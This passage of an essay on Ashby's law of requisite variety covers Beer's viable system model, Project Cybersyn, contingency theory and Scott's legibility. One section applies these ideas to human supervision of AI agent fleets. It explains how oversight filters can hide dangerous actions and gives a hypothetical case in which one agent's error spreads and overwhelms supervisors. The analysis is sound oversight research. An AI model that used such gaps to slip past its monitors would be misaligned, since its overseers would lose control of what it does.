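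There is also a trade-off between scales. When the values of C(n) are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the sum of the components' separate entropies. If each of a thousand agents takes one of two actions with equal probability, each has 1 bit of entropy, so the values must add up to 1,000 bits however the agents are organised.

| Organisation | C(1) | C(2) to C(100), each | C(101) to C(1,000), each | Total |
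|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 independent teams of 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One block of 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

(The figures for the teams assume cuts that separate members of the same team as early as possible.)

Suppose a river may flood on either side, and all thousand agents must go to the same bank to hold it back. This disturbance has 1 bit at every scale up to 1,000. The independent agents have 1,000 bits at scale 1 but none at scale 2, so they can't match it. Now suppose instead that each of a thousand houses may have a leak. This requires 1,000 bits at scale 1. The block has only 1 bit, so it can only send everyone to mend leaks or send no one. The ten teams fail at both tasks, but could handle ten separate emergencies that each needed a hundred people.

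Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam make the same point about policy. A single national education policy will fail if each town has different needs, and having each city set its own policy on international trade would be just as ineffective.

Agents are "independent" here if their actions are uncorrelated, regardless of who gives the orders. If a thousand people hear the same flood warning and each decides to go to the left bank, their actions are correlated, so they count as a block even though nobody commanded them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that their formalism doesn't deal with causes. Two unconnected thermostats that switch on together because their rooms get cold together are still correlated.

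The trade-off also assumes that each agent's variety is fixed. If each of the thousand agents had 2 bits, it could use one for the flood and the other for its own leak. C(1) would then be 1,001 bits, and C(n) would be 1 bit at every other scale up to 1,000, which is enough for both tasks. More capable agents can therefore relax the trade-off, but it remains for any given level of ability.

One advantage of large-scale regulation, Allen and colleagues point out, is that the regulator may be able to use a coarse description of its surroundings. The thousand agents at the river need to know only which side is flooding, which is 1 bit, while mending the leaks requires a separate bit about each house.

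### What a regulator can do and what it will do

A regulator may have responses that it never uses. Chin and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety, and what it will do in operation its effective variety. An office heating system may be powerful enough for the coldest day of the year, but if its owner has capped the output to save fuel, its effective variety is lower, and the office may still get too cold. Chin and colleagues also mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

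Temporal variety, the ability to sense and act often enough, can be treated as one dimension of intrinsic variety. A thermostat that could read the temperature only once a year would lack it, no matter how good its heater was. A guard who passes a door every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to force it unseen.

According to Chin and colleagues, effective variety must meet the variety of the environment. This is a useful correction for anyone who judges an organisation by its staff and equipment. But a regulator with too little intrinsic variety will fail whatever it decides to do, while one with too little effective variety will fail if it carries on as it is, and changing its rules might be enough to save it.

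Chin and colleagues also use "variety" more broadly than Ashby did, because they include power. Their heater fails in a blizzard because it can't produce enough heat. Such a heater might have a hundred settings, or 6.6 bits, which is plenty of variety by Ashby's count, but all of them are too weak. It needs a bigger element, and finer control over the existing one wouldn't help.

### Whether the law is a tautology

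If analysts count disturbances by the responses they require, the law can seem to mean only that a regulator needs as many responses as it needs. Ryan comes close to this criticism when he writes that the way of counting disturbances "does a lot of the work" in the law.

He's right about the counting, but every theorem follows from its definitions, and this one has consequences that are easy to miss. Few people would guess that a tolerance of 1 degree cuts the responses an office needs from 25 to nine, or that a thousand agents with 1,000 bits between them could be unable to meet a 1-bit flood. Even the direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. Ryan reverses it, printing the variety of outcomes as at most V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>, which would mean that any regulator with enough responses is guaranteed to succeed, whereas the law only limits what regulators can achieve.

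The charge is stronger against the way people apply the law. Suppose a consultant says that one company went bankrupt because it lacked requisite variety, and that a rival survived because it had enough. If the only evidence of each company's variety is whether it survived, no outcome could have counted against the explanation.

To make a claim like this checkable, the consultant would have to do the counting before knowing the result. They would have to choose the essential variables and their limits, list the disturbances, work out which disturbances can share a response, and estimate how much buffering there is and how soon each response must come. They should count only responses the company has been seen to use, since a list of its resources would show only its intrinsic variety.

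The office example illustrates such a prediction. If the heating and cooling system had only four settings, it could keep the temperature within 2 degrees of the target for at most 20 of the 25 disturbances, because each setting can handle at most five. At least five disturbances would push the temperature out of that range. If someone tried all 25 and the temperature never left the range, the theorem would still hold, but the description of the office would be wrong. Perhaps the walls absorb more heat than the analyst thought.

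Nobody can list every disturbance that a government might face. An incomplete list can still show that a government has too little variety, because adding disturbances never reduces the number of responses needed, but it can't show that the government has enough. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam accept the same limit on their own measures, which can prove that a system doesn't match its environment but can't prove a match.

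## Filtering what reaches managers and extending what they can do

A manager with too few responses can reduce the variety of situations that reach them or increase the variety of their responses. Stafford Beer, the British consultant who founded management cybernetics, called these attenuation and amplification, and built a method of management around them. He assumed that managers always face more variety than they have in their own responses, because the staff and customers who produce it greatly outnumber them.

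Beer also held that the variety on the two sides tends to become equal whether or not anyone plans it. A manager who receives 300 reports a day and has time for 30 will leave 270 unread, and if nobody has designed a filter, the 30 may just be the ones on top of the pile. Beer wanted people to design the filter deliberately, at the least cost and with the least harm to those affected.

The design has to attenuate the reports going up to managers and amplify the instructions coming down. An instruction to "cut waste by 5%", for example, has to become thousands of particular actions. A company and its customers also need both. A survey attenuates what customers want, and a wide range of products amplifies what the company can offer them.

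| Type | Device | Example | What it discards or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuator | Averaging | A chain reports one sales figure for 200 shops | One shop's collapse, hidden by growth elsewhere |
| Attenuator | Sampling | An inspector opens 50 of 10,000 parcels | Rare faults (if ten parcels are bad, there is a 95% chance of finding none) |
| Attenuator | Long reporting periods | A hospital publishes monthly accounts | Anything that begins and ends within the month |
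| Attenuator | Reporting by exception | A computer reports only readings outside set limits | Slow changes inside the limits |
| Attenuator | Standardisation | A clinic accepts one referral form | Cases that don't fit the form |
| Amplifier | Delegation | A ward nurse may call in extra staff | Local decisions that conflict with one another |
| Amplifier | Standing instructions | A school has a fire drill | Emergencies that the drill's author didn't foresee |
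| Amplifier | Training | A garage teaches its mechanics to repair electric cars | Cost, and a delay before the new skill is available |
| Amplifier | Computer models | A ministry tries out a tax on a simulator | Errors in the model |

Some attenuation is unavoidable. *The organizational digital shadow of the certified cancer center*, a paper on continuously monitoring cancer centres, points out that every representation of an organisation has to leave things out, because none has as much variety as the organisation itself. It also warns of "surveillance by dashboard", where managers use the figures only to check on people and never discuss the figures with them.

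Amplification adds variety to a manager's responses, whereas sending one order to many people only makes a response larger. The added variety must come from a source other than the manager. A manager who makes 20 yes-or-no decisions a day contributes at most 20 bits. If 50 supervisors each make 20 such decisions of their own, the organisation gains up to 1,000 bits, which the supervisors supply using what they can see on the spot.

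Beer judged democracy by the same standard. shiftN's *Systems Library* quotes his complaint that an occasional vote is "not a big enough variety amplifier". A citizen who chooses among four parties every four years conveys at most 2 bits of information by voting in that time.

Sometimes a manager should add variety to the surroundings instead. Gershenson notes that an environment may have too little variety. For example, a factory with a single supplier might help a second one start up. The factory would then have another firm to deal with, but also another response if the first supplier fails.

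### Setting the limits of a filter

Suppose a ministry receives 5,000 readings a day from its factories, one for each indicator, such as coal in stock or staff absences. Its computer reports a reading only if it is more than three standard deviations from its usual average (the standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally spread). If the readings are normally distributed, 0.27% will fall outside these limits even when nothing is wrong, which makes 13 or 14 false alarms a day.

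This is still a large reduction. If each reading can take 1,000 values, the full set could carry up to about 50,000 bits a day, while the pattern of alarms carries only about 135 bits when nothing is wrong.

Moving the limits changes both the number of false alarms and the time it takes to notice a real fault. The table assumes that each day's readings are independent and that a fault shifts the average of one indicator and keeps it there.

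| Limits (standard deviations) | False alarms a day | Average wait to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations | Average wait to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 1.2 days | 6 days |
| 3 | 13.5 | 2 days | 44 days |
| 4 | 0.3 | 6 days | 2 years |

If officials can investigate 20 alarms a day, setting the limits at three standard deviations leaves them some time for real faults. With limits at two standard deviations, they would have to ignore more than 200 alarms a day and would again investigate whichever reports they reached first. With limits at four, they would have almost no alarms to investigate, but a serious fault would go unreported for nearly a week.

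None of these limits detects small faults well, but averaging readings over several days helps. The average of nine daily readings varies only a third as much as a single reading, so a shift of one standard deviation is as easy to see in the average as a shift of three standard deviations is in a single reading. The shift must last nine days before the average fully reflects it.

The figure of 13 or 14 also depends heavily on the assumption that readings follow a normal distribution. Under a distribution with more extreme values (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the same limits would produce about 69 false alarms a day. Real faults may also occur together. A power cut could push 300 readings outside their limits at once, and officials would be overwhelmed if they treated these as 300 separate problems rather than responding once to the power cut.

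### The viable system model

Beer combined these devices in the viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). The model, based on the human nervous system, describes what an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. Beer numbered its five functions Systems 1 to 5. *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations* (Espejo, 2015) calls them implementation, coordination, cohesion, intelligence and policy. A company that owns 20 bakeries can illustrate them.

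Implementation is the work itself, which the bakeries do. Each one deals with its own broken ovens and absent staff. The bakeries should handle most of the variety themselves, because the people who see these disturbances can usually respond without asking anyone.

Coordination keeps the bakeries from disturbing each other. If all 20 want the delivery vans at five in the morning, a shared timetable prevents a daily quarrel that head office would otherwise have to settle.

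Cohesion is the day-to-day running of the company as a whole. Head office agrees with each bakery what resources it will get and what results it must deliver in return, and then mainly has to check the results. This filters out nearly everything that happens in a bakery, so Beer added an audit channel, which uses occasional visits to show head office some of what the reports omit.

Intelligence looks at the outside world and the future. The company might learn that a rival plans to open nearby, or that a new allergen law is coming, while it still has time to develop a response. Policy settles conflicts between present and future needs, such as whether to spend money on repairing ovens or on a new product. It also seems the natural place to decide which variables are essential.

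The model is recursive. Each bakery is itself a viable system with the same five functions, though in a small bakery one person may perform all of them. Each team within a bakery is also a viable system, and the company belongs to something larger, such as an industry.

Recursion can greatly reduce the number of disturbances that reach the top of an organization. Suppose a ministry oversees 20 sectors, each with 20 plants, and each plant has 20 teams. Each of the 8,000 teams meets 100 disturbances a day, which makes 800,000 in all. If every level settles 95% of what reaches it, the teams pass up 40,000, or 100 for each plant. The plants pass up 2,000, or 100 for each sector, and the sectors pass up 100 to the ministry, so no unit at any level has to deal with more than 100 a day.

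But if every level settles only 90%, the ministry receives 800 disturbances a day instead of 100. Doubling the share passed up at each of three levels multiplies the ministry's load by eight, so a modest decline in competence lower down can overwhelm the top. A ministry may cause the same overload by deliberately taking decisions away from its plants.

Filters can also block information that managers need. Beer therefore included an "algedonic" channel, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. An alert goes first to the unit whose performance has changed significantly. If that unit hasn't corrected the problem within a set time, the alert moves up a level, and it keeps moving up until somebody deals with it. Unusually good results can also trigger an alert, so that others can learn from them. The time limit also acts as a filter, since many problems will be over before it runs out,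 but it has to be short where delay is dangerous.

Beer used ratios to compare very different activities. If a mill makes 45 tonnes of cloth a week, but could make 60 with its present machines and 90 with new investment, Beer would call 45/60, or 0.75, its productivity, and 60/90, or 0.67, its latency. Multiplying them gives its performance, 0.5. The same statistical filter can then handle figures for cloth and cement. However, the ratios are only as accurate as the estimates of what the mill could make, and a manager who understates what its present machines can do will look more productive.

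### Project Cybersyn

Beer got to try his ideas on a national scale in Chile, where the socialist president Salvador Allende was quickly nationalising industry. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. *Project Cybersyn*, by the historian Eden Medina, describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Beer that July to ask for advice on managing them. Beer arrived in November.

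The project had four parts: a telex network, statistical software called Cyberstride, an economic simulator called CHECO and an operations room. Chile's national computer centre could spare Beer only one mainframe. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. The team planned to use them to send production figures from the factories to the mainframe.

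Cyberstride was a more sophisticated filter than a pair of fixed limits. It used Bayesian forecasting, which revises predictions as new figures arrive, to judge whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, a sudden step or the start of a linear or exponential trend. Beer expected it to replace long printed reports based on monthly or yearly data, so that the government could concentrate on the industries in greatest need.

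A temporary version of Cyberstride, written by the consulting firm Arthur Andersen in London, produced its first results in March 1972. The permanent version required far more work because Chilean researchers had to study every nationalised enterprise, choose which indicators to monitor and set an acceptable range for each. The team built a prototype operations room in Santiago, and Allende visited it at the end of 1972. But according to MIT's description of Medina's book on the project, Cybersyn was "never completely implemented".

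The telex network did get a serious test in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government extended the network beyond industry and used it to find out which roads were open, keep track of its own trucks and send fuel and raw materials where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive.

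The strike is good evidence that a fast channel to people who can act on what they learn is valuable. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of Beer's design, because officials read the messages and made decisions themselves, without relying on a statistical filter or a finished operations room.

Medina reports that Flores still thought Cybersyn useful but came to doubt that it could do much about the biggest threats to the government, including inflation, a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices and the possibility of violence. In Ashby's terms, better information about factories didn't give the government a response to these disturbances. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government could use the network to locate trucks and open roads, but not to stop opponents from attacking the vehicles. The military overthrew Allende on 11 September.

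Beer drew a different lesson from the first strike. He wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution and consumption, and argued that workers should control the system and model their own factories because they knew the factories best. Practice seems to have fallen short of this. *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes one of the engineers, who called the modelling "fairly technocratic" and "top down" and said it didn't involve talking to the people who ran the machines. In April 1973, Beer complained in an unpublished report that the government wasn't using the technology as he had intended.

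Chile's opposition saw Cybersyn as a tool for surveillance. Rod Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, applied a criterion from political philosophy and concluded that the government's leaders weren't hostile to freedom or democracy. His conclusion applies only to those leaders, and others could have used the same network differently.

Medina sees the project mainly as an example of how politics and technology shape each other. Chile's political experiment made an unusual system possible, and the coup ended that system regardless of its merits. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) is much harsher, calling the project "a masterful branding effort" and arguing that a small, ambitious faction in the government used the disorder of a 1971 textile strike to promote it. Neither account offers much support for the popular idea that Cybersyn was a working planned economy that only a coup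 could stop, though the coup doesn't show that it would have failed either.

### Evidence that the method works

Most of the evidence for Beer's method consists of case studies like this one. Consultants applied the viable system model widely in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s, particularly in Uruguay and Colombia. Case studies can show that managers found the model helpful, but they can't show what would have happened without it. The five functions are also general enough to fit almost any organisation in hindsight, much like the claim that a bankrupt company lacked requisite variety. (Organisation theorists have run statistical tests of whether structure suits environment, but those tests concern fit in general and not Beer's model in particular.)

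Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls such uses of the law "more art than science". He says a large business may maintain thousands of variables, so nobody can calculate its variety. Control also requires that a regulator be closely connected to what it regulates and that no other forces move the same variables. Managers rarely meet either condition. A company may set its prices carefully and still lose control of its sales because a rival is setting prices too. Berrisford's alternatives to adding variety include improving the flow of information, removing rival controllers and dividing what is controlled into more independent parts.

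His complaint about measurement is right for the business as a whole, but managers don't need that number. They can count how many alarms arrive each day, how many they investigate, how many prove to be real and how long a response takes. A company with many branches could also give a new filter to a randomly chosen half of them and compare the results. That would properly test the filter, though not the five-function model as a whole.

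### Supervising fleets of AI agents

Companies now face Beer's problem with AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) uses Beer's ideas to design human supervision for large numbers of agents. Agents handle routine cases, other AI systems investigate the unusual ones, and people decide the few that remain. Severe alerts go straight to a responsible executive. Following Beer's recursion, each department supervises its own agents within limits that the company sets.

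The load can grow faster than the number of agents because agents interact. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 200 form 19,900. Telukunta and colleagues therefore warn that a company which makes agents easier to deploy will outrun its supervisors unless it improves supervision at the same time. They write the requirement as

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

where G is the gain from devices such as automated triage, summaries and AI assistants. They want companies to meet this condition at the busiest moment, since meeting it on average would leave supervisors overwhelmed at the peaks.

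This is a sensible target, but G combines attenuation with amplification, and the difference between them matters. If workload is used as a rough substitute for variety, a supervisor who can judge 60 actions a day while the agents take 12,000 needs a gain of 200. A filter that showed the supervisor one action in 200 at random would nominally achieve that gain, but it would hide 99.5% of the dangerous actions. A company therefore has to test which actions the filter discards as well as how many.

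Telukunta and colleagues also give a version in terms of entropy, with O for oversight and A for the agents' behaviour:

$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A|O)$$

This condition can't serve as a test, because its right-hand side, the mutual information between the oversight and the behaviour, can never exceed the entropy of the oversight, H(O). Even a supervisor who does nothing would pass. Ashby's law sets a minimum for the uncertainty that remains in the outcome, so a proper test would have to measure outcomes.

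Their evidence comes from public records of 62 incidents, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments. AI models coded the incidents, and the first author settled disagreements. In this coding, weak supervision contributed to 69% of the incidents but was the primary failure in only two, partly because the rules assigned each incident to the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it. These studies suggest that supervision often falls short, but they don't measure variety or compare fleets supervised in Beer's way with fleets supervised differently.

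One of their hypothetical cases shows how a filter could fail. An agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records the mistake where other agents will read it. Those agents begin locking accounts, and thousands of plausible alerts reach the human supervisors, who have no easy way to see that a single error caused them all. An AI investigator might spot the common cause, but if it runs on the same underlying model as the agents, it may make the same mistake.

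## Matching an organisation's structure to its surroundings

In Beer's viable system model, every organisation has the same five functions. Contingency theory, which dominated research on organisational design from the 1960s to the early 1980s, holds that no one structure is best everywhere, because an organisation's performance depends on how well its structure fits its environment. A structure that works in a stable industry may fail in a fast-changing one.

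Ashby's law explains why a firm with too few responses for its environment does badly. Contingency theorists expect that a firm will also do badly if it has far more responses than its environment requires, because it pays for specialists, meetings and computers it doesn't need.

### Mechanistic and organic firms

Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker described two kinds of firm in *The Management of Innovation* (1961). In a mechanistic firm, each job has precise duties, and instructions come down a hierarchy. In an organic firm, people redefine their jobs as problems arise and talk to whoever knows the answer, whatever their rank. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suits stable conditions and the organic form suits changing ones.

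A standing procedure is a response chosen in advance. Suppose a mechanistic firm handles 2,000 orders a day and has procedures for all the usual ones. If one order in a thousand is unusual, two a day go up to a manager, who can deal with them carefully. If the market changes and one in ten becomes unusual, the manager gets 200 a day, and the unchanged structure no longer fits the market.

Complexity matters as well as stability, and Henry Mintzberg's *Structure in 5's* (1980) treats the two separately. Mass producers in simple, stable environments tend to keep decisions near the top. In complex but stable environments, Mintzberg expects a "professional bureaucracy", which trains people at length and then leaves most decisions to them. In a hospital, for example, surgeons are highly specialised, but nobody writes them a procedure for every patient.

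### Differentiation and integration

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch asked whether different parts of one firm might need different structures. Their 1967 article, as summarised by the podcast Talking About Organizations, compared six industrial organisations using questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. Each had research, production and sales departments, which faced different parts of the environment. For example, a research chemist may wait years to learn whether a new plastic is any good, while a production manager knows by the end of the shift whether a machine is working.

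Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" to mean the differences between departments and "integration" to mean the quality of cooperation between them. They measured differentiation by how formal each department was, what goals its managers had, how far ahead they looked and how they dealt with other people. Differentiation makes integration harder, since people who think alike find it easier to work together, but the most successful organisations achieved both.

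Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, extended the comparison to the chemical, food and packaging industries. Buteau's summary of the results, *Lessons from Paul R Lawrence and Jay W Lorsch*, reports that the best plastics companies combined high differentiation with high integration, while successful container companies, whose industry was more stable, had less differentiation. In the more successful firms, the people who settled matters between departments had influence because of their knowledge rather than their rank.

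These findings are suggestive, but six firms are too few to rule out luck. If integration had nothing to do with profit, the two most profitable firms would still have the two highest integration scores one time in 15. High profits could also have caused the high integration scores, because a profitable firm can afford to hire people to coordinate its departments, and executives who know their firm is doing well may describe its departments as cooperative.

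### Organisations as information processors

Jay Galbraith, a management researcher at MIT, explained such patterns in terms of information. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel (1986) quote his definition of uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. If a clinic has eight departments and a new patient is equally likely to need any of them, the scheduler needs 3 bits of information to book the right one. A referral letter that narrows the choice to two departments supplies 2 of those bits, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty.

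Galbraith (1968) pointed out in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems* that uncertainty makes plans go out of date. Suppose a factory plans the work of 20 departments every ten working days, and each department has a 1% chance per day of a breakdown or absence that upsets the plan. The chance that the plan lasts all ten days is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or 13%. If the daily risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 82%. A fortnightly plan is therefore good enough at the lower risk, but at the higher risk the factory has to keep revising it.

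Specialisation makes this harder. When one department designs every product and another assembles them all, a delay in one disrupts the other. Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974), which builds on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human thinking, offers four remedies.

| Remedy | Example | Effect | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Later delivery dates, larger stocks | Lowers the load | Delay and idle goods |
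| Self-contained units | Each product gets its own designers and machines | Lowers the load | Duplication and less specialisation |
| Vertical information systems | A computer gives central planners up-to-date figures | Raises capacity | Equipment and staff |
| Lateral relations | Two departments settle a shared problem directly | Raises capacity | Managers' time |

In Ashby's terms, slack either buffers against disturbances, as a stockpile does, or widens the range of acceptable outcomes, as a later deadline does. Self-contained units reduce the disturbances that departments cause one another. Vertical information systems help the centre track what is happening, and lateral relations let people who already know what is happening make some of the decisions. If a firm adopts none of the four, its deliveries will probably be late, which is itself a form of slack.

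In Galbraith's case study, Boeing replaced slack in its schedule with more centralised information. For the 707 and 727, Boeing set overall due dates centrally, left slack in the schedule and let departments make most decisions using local information. Demand for jets jumped after 1964 and every delay now lost Boeing sales, so it cut the slack. For the 747, it kept its specialised departments instead of creating separate units for the wing, tail and body, and spent heavily to bring far more detailed information together in one place.

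Medical clinics made different choices with the same technology. At a rural clinic, doctors decided on the spot whom a patient should see next, and patients queued. The patients were in effect the buffer, and they put up with the wait because many treated the trip almost as a holiday. Patients in a large city wouldn't wait like that. One clinic sent newcomers a long questionnaire to work out in advance which doctors they needed. Another employed 20 people to plan appointments centrally, but no-shows and emergencies kept disrupting the plan. Its doctors lost 15 minutes a day, and its patients waited half an hour per appointment. The clinic switched to a continuously updated system, which added about $75,000 a year to its costs.

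Galbraith saw the clinics as evidence that different combinations can all be effective, but he gave no common measure of their performance. The comparison therefore shows that several arrangements can survive, but not that they work equally well.

He and Donald Marquis also studied 32 research and development projects for NASA and the US Department of Defense. They expected cost and schedule overruns mainly in projects that had many subcontractors, kept staff in functional departments and didn't use PERT, a method of charting a whole project's schedule. Such projects did overrun more, although the result was borderline (t = 2.04). Unexpectedly, the strongest result (t = −2.50) was that the projects least likely to overrun also had many subcontractors and no PERT, but used a dedicated project organisation. Galbraith saw no obvious explanation, but chance is plausible because the analysis fitted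 eight explanatory terms to only 32 projects.

Whether a structure fits also depends on the essential variables. Galbraith mentions earlier work by Marquis and David Straight, who found that functional organisations did better technically than project organisations. A structure might therefore suit a project's budget but reduce the quality of its hardware.

### Noticing what is happening

Galbraith's definition of uncertainty assumes that managers know which questions to ask. The psychologist Karl Weick was more interested in equivocality, where an event has several conflicting interpretations. Daft and Lengel describe uncertainty as not knowing a variable's value, and equivocality as not knowing whether the variable exists.

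Daft and Lengel conclude that managers often lack clarity more than they lack data. If more clerks are resigning, a company can survey them to find out why. But Daft and Lengel doubt that any data could settle whether the company should buy another one. Managers have to discuss this until they agree on what problem the purchase would solve, and more data may confuse them further. Similarly, the answers in a game of twenty questions can pick out one object from about a million, but only if the players know that they are playing twenty questions.

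Weick applied requisite variety to this earlier stage, when people notice and interpret events. In Ashby's game, R always sees which row D has picked. People in an organisation may miss what has happened, because they tend to notice only the differences they have a category for. If a hospital's complaint form has four boxes, managers who read only the totals can't learn about a fifth kind of problem. A group therefore needs some variety in its own experience and ways of thinking to notice the variety outside it.

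Weick also argued that groups should apply fewer fixed rules to ambiguous events and go through more rounds of discussion. Daft and Lengel cite some evidence that people behave this way. In faculty senate meetings, equivocal issues led to frequent rounds of feedback, and managers preferred to discuss ambiguous matters face to face and put clear ones in writing. But these findings don't show that the discussions led to better decisions, and a group can agree on the wrong interpretation. Weick's version of requisite variety is much looser than Ashby's, since there is no agreed way to count interpretations.

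### Requisite complexity

Noticing more differences also creates more work. Max Boisot and Bill McKelvey addressed this with their idea of "requisite complexity", which is more selective than Gershenson's law of the same name. They argued that an organisation will exhaust itself if it tries to respond differently to every stimulus, but will be ruined if it ignores the differences between them.

A retailer that receives 1,000 complaints a week would need 50 full-time staff to investigate each one separately for two hours. It would need almost no staff to send everyone the same apology, but that would not deal with a dangerous fault, such as a heater that catches fire. If all the complaints have just 12 causes, the retailer can meet them with 12 responses. The small number of causes is a constraint in Ashby's sense, and the retailer has to discover it before it can use it.

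However, this doesn't settle where the right balance lies. It is much easier to apply after the fire than before, just as it is much easier to say that a company lacked requisite variety once it has gone bankrupt.

### Testing for fit

Early studies of contingency theory seemed to agree, but later results diverged. Tosi and Slocum (1984) list five later studies of how uncertainty relates to organisations' characteristics, including those by Johannes Pennings (1975) and Claudia Schoonhoven (1981). They also report Schoonhoven's complaint that theorists had defined their variables vaguely and hadn't specified how one affects another.

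Much of the problem was that researchers tested "fit" in different ways. Some checked only whether firms in uncertain environments had flexible structures, and assumed that badly matched firms had disappeared. This doesn't test whether fit improves performance. Others multiplied a score for uncertainty by a score for flexibility and tested whether the product predicted performance. A third method is to measure how far a firm's structure is from an ideal one for its environment.

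These methods can give conflicting results for the same firm. In the table, both scores run from 0 to 10. The gap is the distance between them, so zero is a perfect match. The product is calculated after subtracting the average score of 5 from each score, and a higher product means a better fit.

| Firm | Uncertainty | Flexibility | Gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
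| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 2 | 15 |

A, B and C fit perfectly and D is too flexible when fit is measured by the gap, but D fits best and B worst when it is measured by the product. Two researchers with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about contingency theory without either making an arithmetic error.

A more elaborate method compares many features of an organisation at once with the average profile of the best performers. This better reflects the idea that the parts of a structure have to suit each other. But researchers need to take the profile from one group of organisations and test it on another, because the top performers in any sample will resemble their own average.

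Defenders of the theory can argue that weak results are to be expected. If badly matched firms close or reorganise, a survey will include mostly firms that fit reasonably well, and the small differences in fit between them will explain little of their performance. This may well be true, but the theory then needs a test in which weak correlations would count against it, such as following many firms through a sudden change in their markets.

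*Horses for Courses*, an article in the *MIT Sloan Management Review*, provides some favourable evidence from a postal survey about the subsidiaries of 66 large multinationals in ten countries. It reports that better fit goes with better performance, and calls this one of the few simple and robust findings in organisation theory. It acknowledges, however, that the concept of fit takes little account of constant change in firms and their environments.

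McElheran, Ohlmacher and Yang added a measure of whether a plant prioritises efficiency or flexibility to a compulsory US Census Bureau survey. The survey covers about 30,000 manufacturing establishments and also records their management practices and performance. Chance is much less likely to explain a pattern across that many plants than across 32 projects, although a survey still can't establish what causes the pattern.

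On this evidence, firms in varied and changing surroundings tend to do better with specialised departments, more effort at coordination and fewer fixed rules, though there are many exceptions. None of these studies provides a formula for calculating how many layers of management a firm needs, or how much profit it would lose by having one too many.

Research on computers and organisational structure has had similar trouble. In the 1960s, some researchers expected computers to centralise management and others expected them to decentralise it. Crowston, Malone and Lin, in *Cognitive Science and Organizational Design*, describe the results as very mixed, and partly blame crude descriptions of both the technology and the structure. Galbraith's remedies suggest another reason. A firm can use the same computer to give central planners better figures or to help departments deal with each other directly,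 so cheaper computing may centralise some firms and decentralise others. Predictions that AI will produce larger, more centralised firms face the same difficulty.

The effect of size is easier to see but just as hard to quantify. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, observe that hunter-gatherer groups of a few dozen people had very little hierarchy, farming communities of hundreds often had two tiers, and city-states of thousands needed many more. They suggest that hierarchy and semi-independent units help large societies process information. But they do not work out how structure should change with population, how much communication each arrangement requires, or when a hierarchy becomes a hindrance, and they leave these questions to future models.

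## Making a society simpler so that it can be governed

A company that can't keep up with its surroundings can filter its reports, train its staff or change its structure. A government can also simplify the society it governs, so that there is less to keep up with. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), argues that modern states did this on a huge scale. Earlier states knew very little about their subjects' wealth, land, harvests or even names. Each district had its own customs, which outsiders found hard to follow. Officials replaced these customs with arrangements they could record and compare from the capital, and Scott calls the result legibility.

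Taxation in 17th-century France shows why officials wanted to make society simpler. The main direct tax on land often went unpaid, and no community paid more than a third of its assessment. When the crown ran short, it sold offices, forced people to lend it money and quartered soldiers in towns, which often ruined the towns. The crown didn't know what people could afford, so it couldn't set its demands to match. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, so that the king could review the condition of his whole realm in an hour without leaving his office.

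### Changing the source

Attenuation at the source removes actual differences between things, while a filter only leaves them out of what is reported. If a chain reports one sales figure for 200 shops, for example, the shops still differ from each other.

A cadastral map, which records who owns each plot of land so that the state can tax it, can simplify both the state's picture of a society and the society itself. Suppose one family in a village ploughs a field, its neighbours graze their animals there after the harvest, and anyone may gather wood along the edge. An official who records one owner for the field leaves out the other villagers' rights but doesn't end them. If the courts then recognise only the owner on the map, the neighbours lose their grazing and wood, and the map becomes accurate. Scott argues that a map backed by law creates the system of ownership it was supposed to describe.

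Standard measures also remove variety at the source. If 20 market towns each use a different bushel, comparing grain prices requires a conversion for each of the 190 pairs of towns. A common bushel makes these conversions unnecessary.

Fixed surnames, by contrast, help officials tell people apart. Suppose a district has 1,000 men who share ten given names equally. A tax collector looking for a man called Hans has 100 candidates. If the men also have 100 surnames, spread evenly, the full name picks out one man on average. The neighbours always knew which Hans was which, but now an outsider can tell too. In Ashby's terms, the official is like a distant observer of a semaphore who moves close enough to tell its two arms apart. Legibility therefore reduces the variety of customs while increasing the variety of people and places that officials can distinguish. This lets officials respond more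 precisely. Scott mentions poor relief, public health measures and political surveillance.

### Scientific forestry

Scott's main example is a forest. In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood, which would cut the state's revenue and drive peasants to poach firewood. Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into as many plots as a tree takes years to grow, and cut one plot a year. The income was unsteady because plots of equal size held different amounts of wood.

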